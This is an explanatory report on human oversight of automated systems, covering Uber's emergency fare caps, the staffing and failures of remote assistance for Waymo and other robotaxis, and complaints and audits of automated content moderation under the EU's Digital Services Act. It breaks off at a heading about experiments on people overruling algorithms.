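A cap limits the multiplier but doesn't necessarily remove it. Uber's American formula excluded the three highest-priced non-emergency days of the previous two months, according to Entrepreneur. If the four highest daily multipliers in a city had been 4.0, 3.5, 3.1 and 2.8, the cap would be 2.8. During a blizzard in January 2015, Uber's limit was 2.8 in New York and 2.9 in Boston, while Lyft's was 2, Fortune (2015) reported. The governors had declared emergencies before the storm arrived, so the platforms had time to prepare, which they don't have in an attack.

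In 2018 Uber assigned a 24-hour security centre to detect sudden emergencies. Engadget's *Uber pledges to cap trip pricing during major emergencies* (2018) says staff could cap fares and refund earlier charges, and riders could report an emergency through the app. After a shooting on the New York subway in April 2022, Uber disabled surge pricing and capped fares across the city, according to Fortune (2022). Uber now has regional security centres. If one determines that a major emergency may have occurred, it assesses the situation and can immediately cap prices in the area. Uber also reviews charges that went through by mistake.

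Staff need to know about an emergency before they can override the software's prices. When Sydney's trains once stopped running, Uber said it had received no warning of such a complete outage. Triple M's *Uber To Issue Refunds Following Price Surge During Sydney Train Outage* reports that staff lowered the surge once they knew and that Uber promised to automatically refund anything charged above the new limit.

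In 2023 New South Wales and Uber agreed on a direct line between the company's security centre and the state's transport managers. According to the NSW Government's *The Minns Labor Government and Uber reach Australian first agreement*, Uber will limit surge pricing during serious disruptions but keep some of it to attract drivers. The platform could also charge riders the normal fare and pay the drivers' bonus itself. At €8 per trip, a bonus on 5,000 trips would cost €40,000.

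These arrangements put a human on the loop. A platform could instead hold the multiplier at a ceiling until an employee confirms that the demand has an ordinary cause, such as a concert. The ceiling is hard to set. A ceiling of 2 would barely have lowered the multiplier of 2.1 that one user reported in London. A ceiling of 1.5 would have cut that user's fare by 29%, but it would also apply on many ordinary busy evenings, when a higher price might have brought more cars.

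An emergency cap also does little about everyday price differences. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026) found that Uber's and Lyft's algorithms give customers very different prices for the same rides. A rider can decline a fare, but she sees only her own, so she can't tell whether the person next to her would pay less. Staff who audit the pricing could compare many riders' fares for the same trip and change the algorithm if they found no acceptable reason for the gap.

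## Robotaxis that ask people for help

When a robotaxi is unsure what to do, it sends a question to a remote assistance centre, where an agent answers it or suggests a path. In most services the software can ignore the agent's advice, much as a human driver can ignore software's advice on where to wait for passengers. In February 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars. In the previous two months, its cars had stalled across San Francisco when a blackout led them to send more questions than the agents could answer promptly, and a car in Austin had passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it a wrong answer.

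### Advice and remote driving

A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates over a mobile connection. When the connection lags, the car keeps moving while the driver sees an outdated image. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven American self-driving companies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about four metres in that time.

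In remote assistance, the car's software does all the driving and the agent supplies information. The agent might confirm that a road is closed or draw a path around a parked lorry. A slow answer can leave the car waiting, but the software can still brake for a pedestrian. Drawing a path can take less time than driving it, as *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) points out, so one agent can help many cars.

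Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the agents at Aurora, a self-driving truck company, to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who monitor a flight from start to finish. Waymo's agents wait for requests instead of watching particular cars.

Two companies have tools that let staff move a car remotely as well as give it advice. Tesla told Markey in its letter that staff may take direct control as a last resort, to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for somebody to reach the car. They can take over only at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive at up to 10. At 10 miles an hour, a car travels 1.3 metres during a delay of 300 milliseconds. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2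 miles an hour, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February, Waymo had used it only in training.

### How a Waymo request works

Suppose a Waymo's lane is blocked. The software sends a request for help and keeps looking for a solution itself. A matching system assigns the request to an available human agent certified for that type of question. The agent reviews the scene and suggests a path around the obstacle, and the software checks the path against current sensor data.

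In an example from Waymo's letter to Markey, an agent suggested a path, but the software waited to follow it because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space. The agent then proposed that the car rejoin the road, and it did. After such an exchange, the agent returns to the pool and may next help a car in another city. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds".

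The car's software resolves most requests before an agent replies. Waymo's cars also send requests as an extra check when they could proceed confidently. The agent is therefore in the loop only if the car has to wait for a reply, and is an adviser if the car can drive on without one.

Other requests are simpler, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty. The hardest go to a US-based Event Response Team, which deals with collisions and the police. After a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to move to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board.

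About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad, so a question and its answer take about a fifth of a second longer to travel if the agent is in the Philippines. That matters little when the agent needs several seconds to look at the scene.

Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Waymo's cars were making about 400,000 trips a week in February, which comes to about 1.8 minutes of paid agent time per trip, including time spent waiting for requests. At a hypothetical wage of €20 an hour, the agents cost about €0.59 a trip. Removing them would save little compared with what removing the driver saved.

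### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to the seven companies on 3 February 2026. The table draws on their replies and on figures that Markey's office obtained by asking follow-up questions.

| Company | Where agents work | Delay in one direction | Can agents drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
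| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Zoox | United States | Up to 333 ms | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |

Markey's office criticises these differences and notes that no federal standard sets a limit. But the 300-millisecond finding is about remote driving, and nobody has established what delay makes remote assistance dangerous. Zoox, a robotaxi company, argues that an old picture does no harm because its software would reject any advice that conflicts with what the car detects. That argument is reasonable for obstacles but weaker for questions the software can't answer, since it may have nothing to check the agent's reply against.

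Working conditions differ too. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts, while those at May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, work under eight hours and rest for ten minutes for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo's agents can log out whenever they are tired, and the system reassigns their tasks. Waymo judges them on correctness and handling time, but it published no error rate. If an agent makes a mistake, Waymo withdraws their certificate until they have retrained.

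None of the seven companies disclosed how often people intervene. Waymo and Tesla called such data trade secrets, and Waymo added that competitors could use it to infer its engineering progress and staffing plans. May Mobility said its rate changes constantly and companies don't measure it in a standard way, so the numbers could mislead. Nuro cited security and privacy as well as commercial secrecy. Aurora said only that the frequency varies, and Zoox's letter doesn't address the question.

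Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% by 2026. This suggests that its cars got better at changing lanes, but it doesn't show how often they need help. For example, if there were 1,000 interactions in 2022, about 900 concerned obstacles and 100 concerned other things. The 6% share could then mean about 6 obstacle interactions and 100 others, or about 64 and 1,000, which would be a higher total than in 2022.

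Waymo also argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of its software, because the cars resolve most of them alone. The number can be misleading by itself. If one fleet sends 400,000 requests a week and resolves 90% of them before an agent replies, while another sends 40,000 and resolves none, agents answer 40,000 requests a week for each fleet. This is a good reason to publish the number of answers that cars relied on, and the share that were wrong, alongside the number of requests.

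Markey's office treats frequent requests for help as a sign that the cars are less autonomous than the companies claim. Frequent requests could also reflect caution, since a company can have its cars ask people to confirm decisions that the cars would usually get right. Waymo reported that its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over their first 127 million driverless miles. Human agents were available to help during those miles, so the record can't show how the cars would perform without them.

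### The school bus in Austin

Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals on an undivided road like East Oltorf Street in Austin. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident there. At about 7:55 am on 12 January, a bus was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop.

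Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before an agent in Novi answered "No", and the Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, so six vehicles passed the bus in total, without a crash.

Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Waymo's agents in the Philippines hold Philippine licences, but this agent worked in Michigan. A slow connection is also an unlikely cause, because the bus had its signals on throughout. The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent gave that answer. The agent may have had a poor view, misread the question or answered too quickly.

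The companies had assured Markey that their software would reject dangerous advice. In the cyclist example, the software could do so because the car's sensors detected the cyclist. In Austin, the car had asked about something its software could not determine, so it had no independent way to detect that the answer was wrong. The software is better at rejecting advice that would put the car on a collision course than advice based on a mistaken reading of the scene.

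A company could require a second agent to confirm the riskier answer. Suppose agents are asked 2,000 times whether a school bus has active signals, half of the buses do, and the agents are wrong 1% of the time. With one agent per question, ten cars will pass a bus illegally. If a second agent must confirm every "No", and the two make mistakes independently, the expected number falls to 0.1. The extra check adds about 1,000 reviews, or 17 hours of work at a minute each. It would help less if both agents saw the same unclear picture. The car could also wait until the bus left, which would have done little harm in Austin because the car had no passenger.

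Waymo already knew that its cars had trouble with school buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, had opened an investigation in October 2025 after a case in Atlanta, which it recorded in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted in December, cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while the bus's lights were still on or its stop arm was still out. Waymo had updated the software on all the affected cars by 17 November, eight weeks before the agent's wrong answer.

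On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether that update was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools had documented six. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the query isn't a finding of fault and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

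The NTSB's investigation is also still open. It now includes another case in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The report could show how many of the violations involved an agent. If many did, better software for recognising buses would solve only part of the problem.

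Waymo has since had to correct a similar fault. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed motorway lanes and had not stayed stopped when police signalled them to.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, so the cars could cross without help, but they sometimes sent a request to a human agent to confirm that it was safe and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

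Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo (2026) gives the timeline in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. The first signals failed at about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for help rose far above their usual volume, answers took longer, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

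Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent at least some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to move the other vehicles. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) gives the number of stops as the number of vehicles when it writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Waymo points out that some of the stops were due to ordinary congestion or other drivers. It hasn't published how long they lasted.

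*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo blocked its way. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. The city counted 42 incidents involving self-driving cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes it missed many because staff were too busy to record them.

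Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. Waymo had stopped accepting new passengers, but the cars already on the road still had to return to base.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The two are hard to separate here because Waymo had programmed the cars to wait for a person, which was safe only while one was available.

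Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, questions whether a robotaxi that asks people for help counts as "level 4". On the industry's scale, a level 4 vehicle must reach a safe state without human help, whereas a level 3 vehicle can rely on a person to take over. Smith says a car is arguably level 3 if it pauses in a traffic lane in a way that a human driver wouldn't. By that standard, a level 4 car could pull over to wait for an answer but couldn't wait in a junction.

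Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in questions about dark traffic signals. Staff can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces how often they request confirmation. At a city hearing in March, Waymo apologised and described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to disclose its ratio of agents to cars or say when it would increase capacity. The city has asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet.

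### Why 70 agents can be enough one day and too few the next

In an invented example, 70 agents who take one minute per request can answer 4,200 requests an hour. If 3,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours, they send 1,500 requests an hour and keep an average of 25 agents busy. At the same rate, the 4,488 cars that Waymo had in November would send only 2,244 requests an hour.

If the power goes out in part of a city and the 800 robotaxis there each start requesting help ten times an hour, they send 8,000 requests an hour. The other 2,200 continue at their usual rate and send 1,100.

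| Situation | Requests per hour | Agents needed at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 1,500 | 25 |
| Blackout, ten questions per car per hour | 9,100 | 152 |
| Blackout, three questions per car per hour | 3,500 | 58 |

With 70 agents, the second situation produces a long queue. It levels off when the average wait reaches about eight minutes, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't send another question. At that point, about 480 of the 800 cars in the blackout are standing still. Moving the agents closer could save only a fifth of a second.

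Most of this queue forms within ten minutes, so a company that calls in extra staff after noticing the problem will be too late for the first jam. Keeping 152 agents on duty every day would mean paying more than 120 people to wait. The last row of the table shows a cheaper option. If the company tells the cars about the blackout and they then need only three confirmations an hour, the original 70 agents can cope. Waymo's ability to mark an area works this way.

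This amounts to lowering the confidence threshold for one type of question, much as a support team can automate some tickets and not others. It also means accepting that some cars will cross a dark junction when an agent would have told them to wait. Before a blackout happens, a company should weigh that risk against the harm hundreds of stationary cars would cause, including delays to ambulances.

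The usual staffing calculations can miss this danger because they assume that requests arrive independently. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* examines what happens when they arrive in groups. Suppose a burst pipe closes a road on a normal day and 100 cars request help at once. About 25 of the 70 agents are already busy, so about 55 cars have to wait, although the average for the day barely changes. The company could serve all 100 cars by sharing one answer among them.

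The order in which agents answer requests also affects the delays. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the blackout. If five cars are waiting in a line, answering any of the last four doesn't help until the first one moves. Smith suspects that companies have inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which can make delays longer than the staff shortage alone would. An agent who sees one car at a time can't correct this, so the software that assigns requests has to take the cars' positions into account.

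### Fewer remote drivers than vehicles

Some companies plan to have people drive cars remotely for the whole trip. This needs far more staff than remote assistance, but a remote driver who finishes a trip in the north of a city can immediately drive a different car in the south. *Human in the Loop Automation* (Benjaafar, Wang and Yang, 2025) calculates how many drivers such a service needs, and finds that the service can sometimes serve more customers by employing fewer drivers.

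The model has a fixed number of cars and no more remote drivers than cars. Customers request rides at random times and places, and the platform assigns each customer the nearest idle car and any free driver. The driver steers the car to the customer and then to the destination, parks it and becomes available again. In the main version, customers leave immediately if no driver is free.

The result depends on the time it takes to reach a customer. When many cars are idle, one is usually close by. When almost none are, the nearest may be on the other side of the city, and the driver spends a long time driving an empty car. Yang (2023), in *Essays on On-Demand Transportation Services*, uses this approximation, where s is the average length of a trip in minutes:

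**driver's time per customer = s + s / √(idle cars + 1)**

If trips take ten minutes and 99 cars are idle, a pickup takes one minute and the driver spends 11 minutes on the customer. If no cars are idle, the pickup takes ten minutes and the driver spends 20.

In Yang's example, a platform with 4,000 cars receives 500 requests a minute for ten-minute trips. Carrying passengers would by itself occupy 5,000 cars. The table applies the formula to this case.

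| Remote drivers for 4,000 cars | Average pickup time | Requests served per minute, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 8.0 minutes | 222 |
| 3,850 | 0.8 minutes | 356 |
| 3,500 | 0.4 minutes | 335 |
| 3,000 | 0.3 minutes | 291 |

With 4,000 drivers, nearly every car is in use, so each new customer gets a car from far away. With 150 fewer drivers, at least 150 cars are always idle and spread around the city. Pickups become much shorter, and the remaining drivers serve 60% more customers. Below about 3,850 drivers, pickups are already so short that further cuts mainly reduce the number of people available to drive.

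Yang calls this the supply-limited regime, in which the platform has too few cars for the demand. In this regime, cutting drivers helps if the platform completes more trips per minute on average than when every driver is busy. The example meets this condition, because the platform averages 222 trips per minute with 4,000 drivers but completes only 200 when all of them are busy.

In the intermediate regime, the platform has just enough cars. With 5,600 cars and as many drivers, it can serve all 500 requests a minute as long as some cars stay idle. But if a burst of requests puts every car in use, pickups take longer and the platform serves only 280 requests a minute. It can stay in this state for a long time before it recovers. In Yang's simulation, a limit of 5,250 drivers prevented these swings. Limiting drivers in this regime can bring only a small gain in customers served, but if customers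 are willing to wait, it can keep the queue from growing without end.

In the supply-rich regime, where there are plenty of cars, cutting drivers never improves service but does little harm. With 12,000 cars, the same demand keeps only about 5,060 drivers busy at a time, so 6,000 would usually be enough. Yang proves that in very large systems of this kind, a platform can cut the number of drivers by at least half with little loss of service. Benjaafar and colleagues report that experiments with New York taxi data support the findings.

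The surprising part of the result comes from turning customers away before the cars run out. A platform with ordinary drivers could also do this, by refusing any match in which the nearest car is too far away or by raising prices until fewer people request rides. Yang discusses both methods. The saving in the supply-rich regime, however, requires drivers who can switch between cars.

The model assumes that remote drivers are as fast as drivers in the car, that parking is always available and that the connection never fails, and it leaves out safety. Even under these assumptions, there is one remote driver for every two cars (6,000 for 12,000), compared with one Waymo agent for every 43. But a remote driver controls the car for the whole trip, so a blackout would not suddenly require more people per car. It could still slow every trip, and if the mobile network also failed, every car would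 lose its driver at once.

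## Content moderation: automated removal and human appeals

Social media companies use software to make most removals and usually review a removal afterwards only if a user complains. In the first half of 2025, software made 19.3 million of the 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts, photos and comments on Facebook in the European Union, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge content moderation decisions. In about two years, users challenged 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

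### From a removed listing to a complaint

Suppose Petra, the fictional driver, offers her spare phone for sale on Facebook Marketplace. Her photo closely resembles one that a seller of counterfeits once used, so the software removes the listing.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes three kinds of moderation tools. Rate limits restrict how quickly an account can post, which stops many automated accounts. Matching tools look for copies of material that Meta has already found to break its rules. AI models estimate how likely new material is to break a rule, then leave it alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or send it to a human moderator. Moderators first receive the posts that could do the most harm or are spreading fastest.

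Meta first tests a new tool without letting it act, as Uber did with its fraud rules, and has people check the results. After the launch, engineers track how many users complain and how many of those complaints succeed. If Petra's complaint shows that Meta's list of counterfeits contains an ordinary product photo, deleting that photo prevents the same mistake for other sellers.

Petra receives a notice with the reason and can request a review. People who report a post can also complain if Facebook leaves it up. They did so about 1.9 million times in the first half of 2025, and Facebook then removed the content in about 10% of cases.

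### Does a person have to read every complaint?

Article 17 of the DSA requires platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content or account, and to say whether they used automated means. Article 20 requires them to provide an easy-to-use complaints system. Article 20(6), reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated means alone.

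Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the DSA doesn't require a person to read every complaint. They point to the law's preamble, which says complaint systems should be "subject to human review". They would rather have experts study representative samples and use what they learn to improve the software. But they think nearly anyone who loses a whole account should be able to reach a person.

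Their interpretation fits the word "supervision". However, Article 20(6) sets conditions for the decisions themselves, and a preamble can't override an article. A platform that lets software reject complaints without human involvement is therefore taking a legal risk.

Griffin and Stallman also consider it impractical for people to review every contested decision, but that depends on how long each review takes. TikTok received about 2.5 million complaints a month in the second half of 2025, according to *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* ("A glossy picture of transparency?", 2026), a study by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati. At one minute per complaint and 150 working hours a month, TikTok would need about 280 reviewers. At five minutes, it would need about 1,400, or 38% of its moderators for EU languages. TikTok could therefore have someone glance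 at every complaint, but careful reading would occupy much of its staff. Griffin and Stallman expect such brief reviews to become rubber-stamping.

Instagram decided half of its complaints within about 12 minutes, while the median at X was 104 hours. The Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati notes that the companies' reports don't show whether people or algorithms handled these complaints. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's system for challenging decisions did not comply with the DSA, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

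### What TikTok, Facebook and Instagram report

Since July 2025, platforms have had to use a common template for their reports. The table covers the first six months under the new rules. The precision and recall figures come from *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), and the rest come from the Danish study.

| July–December 2025, EU | TikTok | Facebook | Instagram |
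|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions on the platform's own initiative, per month | 42.2 million | 28.0 million | 9.1 million |
| Stated precision of the software | 97.6% | 96% | 97% |
| Stated recall of the software | 93.8% | 52% | 73% |
| Complaints per month | 2.5 million | 1.1 million | 1.4 million |
| Complaints that led to a reversal | 46% | 30% | 40% |
| Moderators for EU languages | 3,674 | 7,704, shared with Instagram | 7,704, shared with Facebook |

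Precision is the share of the software's removals that are correct, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that it catches. Facebook also reported an accuracy of 100%. Accuracy can round to 100% even when recall is 52%, because it also counts the harmless posts that the software correctly leaves alone. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts break the rules, and the software removes 520 of them along with 22 harmless ones. Its precision is 96% and its recall 52%, but it classifies 99.95% of all posts correctly.

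TikTok's figures are harder to reconcile. It removed 112 million items in those six months, 93.8% of them automatically, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. If 2.4% of the automated removals were wrong, TikTok made about 2.5 million such mistakes. But it reversed about seven million decisions after complaints. Some of the reversals concerned measures other than removal, since TikTok limits the visibility of posts more often than it removes them. Others may have concerned earlier decisions or reported posts that TikTok had left up. TikTok may also give users the benefit of the doubt when they complain. If these explanations don't account for the gap, its software makes more mistakes than the stated precision suggests.

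The number of moderation decisions is uncertain. Platforms must send a record of each decision to a public EU database. Trujillo and colleagues found 169 million TikTok decisions of the main type in the database, compared with 259 million in TikTok's own report. Meta reported extensive automation but didn't mark any decision in the database as fully automated.

The totals also combine subjects with very different outcomes. In the first half of 2025, Facebook restored posts after 55% of complaints about removals for nudity but only 12% of complaints about removals for hateful conduct. On Marketplace, it removed 3.8 million listings like Petra's for infringing intellectual property. Sellers complained about 1.3% of these removals, and Facebook restored the listing in 3% of those cases. Meta warns that some complaints and restorations relate to earlier periods, so these percentages are approximate.

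### Why a reversal rate is hard to read

The 3% on Marketplace could mean that the software is very good at recognising counterfeits, or that reviewers reject complaints without looking closely. In the invented example below, two platforms each remove 100,000 posts. On both, half of the users whose posts were wrongly removed complain, as do 4% of those whose posts were rightly removed.

| | Accurate software, careful reviewers | Poor software, careless reviewers |
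|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Complaints about wrong removals | 500 | 5,000 |
| Complaints about correct removals | 3,960 | 3,600 |
| Posts restored | 490 | 936 |
| Reversal rate | 11% | 11% |
| Wrong removals that remain | 550 | 9,100 |

The careful reviewers catch 90% of the mistakes they review, and the careless ones catch 18%. Both groups restore 1% of the posts that the software removed correctly. The reversal rates are the same because the second platform makes many errors but its reviewers miss most of them.

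Half of the wrong removals are not counted in the reversal rate because nobody complains about them. A creator who has lost income is more likely to complain than a teenager whose comment was removed. Some users don't realise that a platform has restricted their post, and others give up on a confusing form. A platform that makes complaining easier may receive more complaints about minor mistakes, and its reversal rate could rise or fall even if its software stays the same.

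Software can also raise the reversal rate by reversing easy cases. Suppose 2,000 of the complaints at the second platform concern copies of one harmless picture that a matching tool had listed by mistake. An engineer deletes the entry and the software restores the 2,000 posts. The reversal rate rises from 11% to about 30%, although the reviewers are no more careful than before. Something similar could explain why Facebook restored about 39,000 posts after 41,000 complaints about cybersecurity removals, a rate of 94%.

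Undecided complaints can lower the reported reversal rate. X's rate was 6%, but about 70% of its complaints had received no decision. Among the complaints X had decided, the rate was about 21%.

### What a random audit would add

An audit samples from all removals, including those that nobody contested. If experts examine 1,000 randomly chosen removals from each platform in the example, they will find about 10 mistakes at the first and 100 at the second. The margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points for the first platform and two for the second. At five minutes per post, each audit takes about 83 hours.

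The experts can test the reviewers with a second sample of 200 rejected complaints. They would find two or three mistakes at the first platform and about 107 at the second. They shouldn't see the earlier verdicts, because automation bias could lead them to agree with the software.

Finding rule-breaking posts that the software missed takes more work. If one in 1,000 of the remaining posts breaks a rule, a random sample of 10,000 will contain only about ten violations. The auditors could sample more heavily from groups of posts where violations are more likely, then weight the results to represent the whole platform. They would also need separate samples for less common languages, which a single EU-wide sample would barely include.

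Meta audits random samples of decisions by its software and its reviewers. But the accuracy measure it published for the first half of 2025 was the share of automated decisions that it later reversed, 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. It acknowledged that some reversals don't correct an error and that some errors are never reversed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) later introduced a worldwide measure of precision. The DSA already requires yearly external audits of the largest platforms, as KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* (2026) describes, so outside auditors could draw the samples themselves. Petra would still need to complain, because a sample used to estimate the error rate for a million listings probably won't include hers.

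### Appeals to an outside body

Article 21 of the DSA lets users take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Its staff check whether a decision follows the platform's own rules. The platform must engage in good faith but doesn't have to accept the result.

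The Centre made about 10,300 decisions, after an average of 65 days. In 72% of them, the platform had not supplied the content, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. It examined the content in the other 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. Including the defaults would raise users' success rate to 88%, but the Centre did not assess whether the platforms' decisions in those cases were right.

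Among the cases it examined, the Centre overturned 63% of decisions to leave content up, 52% of removals and 35% of account suspensions. The figure for suspensions is based on fewer than 150 cases, although more than 5,000 eligible users had contested a suspension, so most of these users received only a default ruling. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the post that had led to the suspension.

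These percentages don't measure the platforms' overall error rates either, because users and organisations choose which disputes to submit. More than 1,000 of the cases the Centre examined came from three groups that focus on hate speech. Such groups probably select clear violations, and the Centre sided with them 68% of the time. In only a handful of these cases does it know that the platform carried out the Centre's decision.

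The Centre's funding could raise doubts about its independence from both platforms and users. It started with a grant from the trust that administers Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ (2025) reports that platforms will fund it in future by paying a fee for each case, so rulings that attract more users could increase its income.

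In December 2025, a Czech photographer contested Facebook's removal of an artistic nude photo in which the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The Centre recommended restoring the photo for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026. A person who compared the photo with the rule could have corrected the mistake at the first complaint.

### Fewer human moderators

TikTok reported 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in its report for the first half of 2026, a 41% fall, according to Social Media Today. It added 64 moderators over the latest six months, while software made 94.1% of its 104 million removals. Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 to 5,900 between its two reports of 2026. Social Media Today suggests this decline could be part of Meta's plan to replace human moderators with AI.

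TikTok says in its *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* that it is testing large language models to make moderation faster and more accurate. Automation can also spare people from distressing material. Griffin and Stallman describe moderation as repetitive and psychologically taxing, often with poor pay and strict quotas. They favour a smaller workforce with better pay and training, but job cuts alone don't improve either.

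Meta may also need fewer moderators because it enforces fewer rules. The Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati cites a finding by the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar that moderation on Instagram in the EU fell by 74% during 2025, after Meta changed its policies. Meta says it used automated systems more selectively that year to reduce mistakes. The drop in staff is therefore weak evidence that AI now does the same work equally well.

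The Danish centre worries about moderation in smaller languages, and also warns that automated systems may examine reports less thoroughly than people do. TikTok had 27 Danish-speaking moderators in 2023 and 11 in late 2025, although children aged 8 to 17 account for an estimated 43% of viewing time on TikTok in Denmark. Snapchat increased its Danish-speaking moderators from 15 to 56. These counts don't show how many hours anyone works, and some platforms count a multilingual moderator once for each language.

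A language with more moderators can still have a higher reversal rate. Facebook and Instagram together reported 2,961 Spanish-speaking moderators and three who spoke Estonian in late 2025. Earlier that year, Facebook had reversed 20.6% of its automated decisions on Spanish posts and 6.4% of those on Estonian ones. The software might make fewer mistakes in Estonian, or there might be too few people to find them. An audit by Estonian speakers could show which explanation is right.

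Better software would also reduce errors by more than it reduces the need for reviewers. If the second platform in the example halved its wrong removals to 5,000, complaints would fall by only 27%, from 8,600 to about 6,300. Most of the remaining complaints would come from users whose posts did break the rules, and someone would still have to separate those from the valid complaints.

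## Experiments on people who can overrule an algorithm

Platforms publish little about whether their reviewers improve on the software, so the best evidence comes from experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues. In both, people made the final decision after seeing an AI system's answer.

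| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photos of birds | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people using the AI were 14 percentage points more accurate than people alone, but four points less accurate than the AI alone. The comparison with people alone shows whether software helps a company's staff. A company that already has the software and is considering adding a reviewer needs the comparison with the AI alone, which many studies don't report.

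### What people add on average

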